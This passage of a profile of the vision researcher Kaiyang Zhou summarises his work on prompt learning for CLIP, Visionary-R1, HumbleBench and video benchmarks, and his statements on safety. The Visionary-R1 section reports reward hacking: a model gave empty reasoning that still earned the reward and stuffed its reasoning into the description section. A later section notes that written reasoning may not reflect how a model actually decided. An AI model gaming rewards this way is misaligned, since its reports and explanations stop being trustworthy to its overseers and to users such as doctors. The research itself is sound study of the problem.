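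Zhou was the second of four authors on the survey and the twelfth of 16 on OpenOOD. He also lists *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), on which he was the second of three authors, after Yang.

Full-spectrum detection combines out-of-distribution detection with domain generalization. The detector has to reject new categories but accept familiar ones in an unfamiliar style.

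## What has he done with vision-language models, and what has he said about safety?

At NTU, Zhou moved from making small networks more robust to adapting a large one, CLIP. CLIP already works on many kinds of pictures without further training, so he had to improve it on a particular task without damaging what it had already learned.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has two networks, called encoders, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image-text pairs so that the vectors of a matching pair point in similar directions.

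To classify a picture, a user writes a prompt for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The software compares each prompt's vector with the picture's vector and turns the similarities into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(cos(wᵢ, f) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, f) / τ)

Here f is the picture's vector, wᵢ is the vector of the prompt for category i, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. If the similarities are 0.30 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat" and τ is 0.01, the probability of "dog" is about 99%.

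The wording of the prompt matters a lot. In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) report that adding the word "a" before the category name raised accuracy by more than 5% on Caltech101, a set of pictures of ordinary objects. People had to find good wording by trial and error, and could never be sure they had found the best.

### CoOp

CoOp, short for Context Optimization, automates the search. CLIP's text encoder doesn't work on words directly. It first converts them into vectors of 512 numbers each. CoOp keeps the vectors for the category name and replaces those for the surrounding words with vectors that it trains:

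t = [V]₁ [V]₂ … [V]ₘ [category name]

Training needs only a few labelled pictures per category. The software measures the classifier's error and works backwards through the text encoder to find how each number in the vectors should change. Both encoders stay fixed, so with four trained vectors, CoOp adjusts only 2,048 numbers. The version of CLIP that Zhou used in his next paper has about 150 million. All the categories normally share the same vectors, so users can still add new categories.

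Zhou and colleagues tested CoOp on 11 datasets, including pets, cars, aircraft, textures and satellite images. With 16 training pictures per category, it beat hand-written prompts by about 15 percentage points on average, and by more than 45 on the satellite images. Some gain was to be expected, since hand-written prompts need no training pictures. But CoOp also did better overall than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors with the same pictures. CoOp's trained prompts are hard to interpret, however, because their vectors need not correspond to real words.

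### The flaw in CoOp, and CoCoOp

The same four researchers soon found a serious problem with CoOp. In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) split the categories in each of the 11 datasets into two halves, trained prompts on one half, and tested them on each half separately. CoOp's prompts had overfitted, so they worked well for the categories in the training pictures but badly for the others.

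Their remedy was CoCoOp, or Conditional Context Optimization, which changes the prompt for every picture. A small extra network, h, takes the picture's vector x and produces one new vector, which the software adds to each of the trained ones:

vₘ(x) = vₘ + h(x)

They reasoned that a prompt fitted to each picture, rather like a caption, would depend less on a particular set of categories.

| Average over 11 datasets (%) | Seen categories | Unseen categories | Harmonic mean |
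|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, hand-written prompts | 69.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| CoOp | 82.7 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| CoCoOp | 80.5 | 71.7 | 75.8 |

CoOp gained 13 points over plain CLIP on seen categories but lost 11 on unseen ones, so training did not improve the harmonic mean, a kind of average that is low if either number is low. CoCoOp recovered most of the loss on unseen categories. Neither method beat plain CLIP on those categories on average, though CoCoOp did on four of the 11 datasets.

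That comparison is somewhat unfair to CoCoOp, because people had tuned CLIP's hand-written prompts using all the categories in the test data, including those treated as unseen. CoCoOp also did best when the model had to choose among all the categories at once, which is closer to real use, scoring 69.1% against 65.2% for CLIP and 65.6% for CoOp.

Changes of style caused much less trouble. Zhou and colleagues trained prompts on ImageNet and tested them on four altered versions of it, including one of sketches. CLIP averaged 57.2%, CoOp 59.3% and CoCoOp 59.9%. So even CoOp's prompts, which failed when the categories changed, still worked under the kind of shift that Zhou had studied in his domain generalization work.

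CoCoOp is slow, though, because the text encoder has to process a new set of prompts for every picture. The researchers trained it on one picture at a time to keep memory use down.

### What later researchers found

CoCoOp clearly improved on CoOp, but perhaps not for the reason its inventors gave. In *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced each picture's vector with the same random noise, and CoCoOp did better than it had with the real vectors.

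With fixed noise, the extra network always produces the same vector, so the prompt no longer depends on the picture. The advantage over CoOp must then come from something else, perhaps from how the extra network affects training. Zhou and his colleagues had ruled out the simple explanation that CoCoOp has more numbers to train, because a CoOp prompt with 60 vectors, nearly as large as CoCoOp, did worse on ImageNet's unseen categories than one with four. Zhang and colleagues got better results with their own method, which makes the prompt depend on the category's name. They were promoting that method, but the noise test is a strong objection whatever the method's merits.

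By late 2026, prompt learning looked less important, because a better model had from the start most of the gains that years of adaptation had added to CLIP. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) used the same 11 datasets as CoOp and drew their training pictures in the same way. PE-Core-L, a newer vision-language model, scored 83.8% with no training pictures, against 65.3% for CLIP. The best results they found in earlier papers using CLIP were 83.8% with eight pictures per category and 86.8% with 16.

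They then trained a simple classifier on PE-Core-L's vectors, treating each category's name as one more labelled picture. The classifier reached 87.1% with one real picture per category and 91.4% with 16. More elaborate methods using the same vectors did not do materially better.

The flaw Zhou's team found in CoOp also proved hard to remove. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that prompt-learning methods still usually got worse at new categories as they got better at the ones they were trained on.

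### Visionary-R1

At HKBU, Zhou's group works mostly with models that write answers to questions about images. He is usually the last author on these papers, a position that in this field normally goes to the head of the group.

In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) wanted to teach a vision-language model to reason without examples of reasoning. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that had worked well for text. The model writes eight responses to each question. The software scores them and trains the model to make those above the group's average more likely.

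When the model was rewarded only for correct answers in the right format, it learned shortcuts. Many training questions were easy enough to answer with a line or two of empty reasoning, and the model did the same on harder ones. One test question showed a chart of the number of boxes in each shipment and asked how many shipments had exactly 56. The model wrote that it needed to look for the number 56 and answered "1", but the correct answer was 0.

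Visionary-R1 has to describe the image in detail before it reasons and answers. Its reward is

R = accuracy + format + 0.1 × caption

where each part is 0 or 1. To decide the caption part, the software gives the description to the language part of the same model, without the image, and checks whether it can answer the question from the description alone.

The caption reward can have a large effect despite its weight of 0.1, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses to an easy question are correct and in the right format. Without the caption reward, they would all score 2 and the model would learn nothing from them. If four have a useful description, those score 2.1 and the rest 2.0. Rescaling turns these scores into +1 and −1, so the description alone determines which responses are reinforced. The caption reward therefore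 has the most influence on easy questions, which are where the shortcuts came from.

The training data were 272,600 questions with answers, from 11 public datasets. The starting model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has about three billion parameters.

| Accuracy (%) | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| Trained to copy the answers | 54.6 | 7.0 | 61.9 | 80.7 |
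| Ordinary GRPO | 61.8 | 20.3 | 54.3 | 78.6 |
| Visionary-R1 | 69.4 | 24.7 | 66.5 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 63.8 | 31.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 67.7 | 37.9 | 65.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 63.9 | 19.2 | 59.1 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 90.1 |

MathVista and MathVision test mathematical reasoning about images, while the other two tests are broader. The improvement over ordinary GRPO is large and consistent. Xia and colleagues also write that their model surpassed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on three of the tests, but their own scores put GPT-4o slightly ahead on MMBench. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were well ahead on MathVision. All three competing models were from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available for comparison, scored far higher on every test.

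Besides having the model describe the image, the researchers gradually reduced GRPO's penalty for straying too far from the starting model during training. In a smaller experiment, Visionary-R1 scored 64.6% on MathVista with this schedule. With the usual fixed penalty, it scored 60.9%, below the untrained model's 61.5%, because its output became long and meaningless partway through training. With a weaker fixed penalty, the model put brief reasoning in the description section and left the reasoning section empty. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning a model earns the reward without doing what its designers intended.

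### DualMindVLM and VideoOdyssey

Visionary-R1 writes at length about every image, even when the question is trivial. Lin, Chi and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this waste with DualMindVLM, described in *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models*. They labelled each training question for short or long thinking based on the natural length of the starting model's answers, then used GRPO to teach the model to choose between the two. Accuracy on MathVista rose from 68.2% to 75.6%, while the average response shrank from 205 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 184. Across six tests, DualMindVLM used an average of 40% fewer tokens than the most accurate rival on each test.

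Years after his 2018 video summarizer, Kaiyang Zhou returned to video as last author of *VideoOdyssey* (He, Jiayi Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test built on 100 videos with an average length of 109 minutes. Its questions, such as how many times a man appears in the whole video, often can't be answered from a short clip. For the questions that rely on pictures alone, a person has to watch an average of 16 minutes without a break to be sure of the answer.

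People scored 84.4% on these questions and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 56.3%. However, the models received at most 128 frames from each video, or about one every 51 seconds for a video of average length, so some of the gap must be due to the footage they weren't given.

### HumbleBench

Zhou's earlier work on out-of-distribution detection, including OpenOOD, was about classifiers that should decline to answer when a picture fits none of their categories. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests for a similar ability in models that answer questions. Its benchmark, HumbleBench, has 22,831 multiple-choice questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Every question has "None of the above" as an option, and it is the right answer for about 15% of them.

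GPT-4-Turbo drafted 41,843 questions from detailed annotations of 4,500 images. Four members of the team checked each question against its image, deleted 45% and corrected another 11%. A revised version of the paper includes results for 27 models, some from 2026.

| Model | Correct when a listed answer was right (%) | Chose "None" when it was right (%) | Chose "None" when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
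| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.0 | 34.6 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6 | 51.8 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.8 | 52.4 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 38.4 | 3.1 |
| Visionary-R1 | 75.7 | 34.0 | 4.1 |
| Cambrian | 53.9 | 65.3 | 28.6 |

Qwen3-VL-235B was the best model at picking a right answer but missed about two-thirds of the cases where no answer was right. Cambrian answered "None" most often when that was correct, mainly because it gave that answer so often overall.

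Telling the 20 open models to be cautious had a similar effect. The average rate at which they correctly chose "None" rose from 25.7% to 37.4%, but they also wrongly chose it about twice as often. Tong and colleagues calculated how well the models separated questions where "None" was correct from those where it was not, regardless of how readily they chose it, and found no improvement.

They also replaced the images with random noise, so that "None" was the only sensible answer. The open models gave a specific answer 46% of the time. Visionary-R1 did so 44% of the time, even though it had learned to describe an image before answering.

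Five people answered some of the same questions. When "None" was right, they chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the best model, but they were worse than the strongest models at picking a listed answer. Each person saw only eight ordinary questions for which "None" was right, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On another set, altered so that no listed answer was right, people chose "None" 62.0% of the time. GLM-4.1V-Thinking, an open model, did so 60.8% of the time, although it had one fewer wrong answer to reject.

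### What he has said about safety

Zhou's clearest statement in his own words is in his interview with HKBU, where he said he wants AI with broad abilities in seeing and reasoning that can also "act safely and reliably in the unpredictable real world". He explained what he meant by seeing, reasoning and acting, but not by "safely". By acting, he meant turning what a model sees and works out into precise signals that something can act on. He also said he wants models to learn with little human supervision and to work across domains, which has been a theme of his research since his doctorate.

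He leads a project called *A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Framework for Responsible Visual Decision-Making*, which runs from January 2025 to December 2027. HKBU's description of the project has no named author, though Zhou probably wrote or approved it as the project's leader. The project is about explanation and accountability, especially in medicine and self-driving cars, where a wrong decision can be fatal. A common way to explain a vision model's decision is to highlight the parts of the image that influenced it most, but according to the description, this doesn't show why those parts matter. The project aims to build a model that reasons in ordinary language and bases its decision on that reasoning, so that people can find errors and biases.

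A model's written reasoning may not be the real basis for its answer. Zhou's group found this problem in their work on Visionary-R1, when ordinary GRPO produced correct answers to easy questions after reasoning that explained almost nothing. A doctor who relied on such an explanation could be badly misled. Rewarding a model for useful descriptions helps, but it does not prove that the model used them to reach its answers.

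Zhou and his fellow editors also made joint statements for the 2023 IJCV special issue on large vision models. The *Call for Papers*, which Zhou hosts on his website, lists several dangers: the cost and environmental impact of training, gender and racial biases that come from uneven web data, and weak commonsense reasoning. It also mentions that the models are too big for many researchers to retrain.

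Their editorial for the finished issue introduces 11 papers, chosen from 24 submissions, on training large models, adapting them and making them robust. The editors call robustness vital for practical use and discuss misleading patterns in training data, unfamiliar inputs and unbalanced datasets. They don't return to environmental impact or to gender and racial bias.

None of these texts discusses catastrophic risk from AI, regulation, or alignment in the sense of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The project description uses "alignment" to mean matching a model's representation of images to its representation of language. The texts are only a short interview and a few documents about computer vision, so the omission does not show what Zhou thinks about these subjects.
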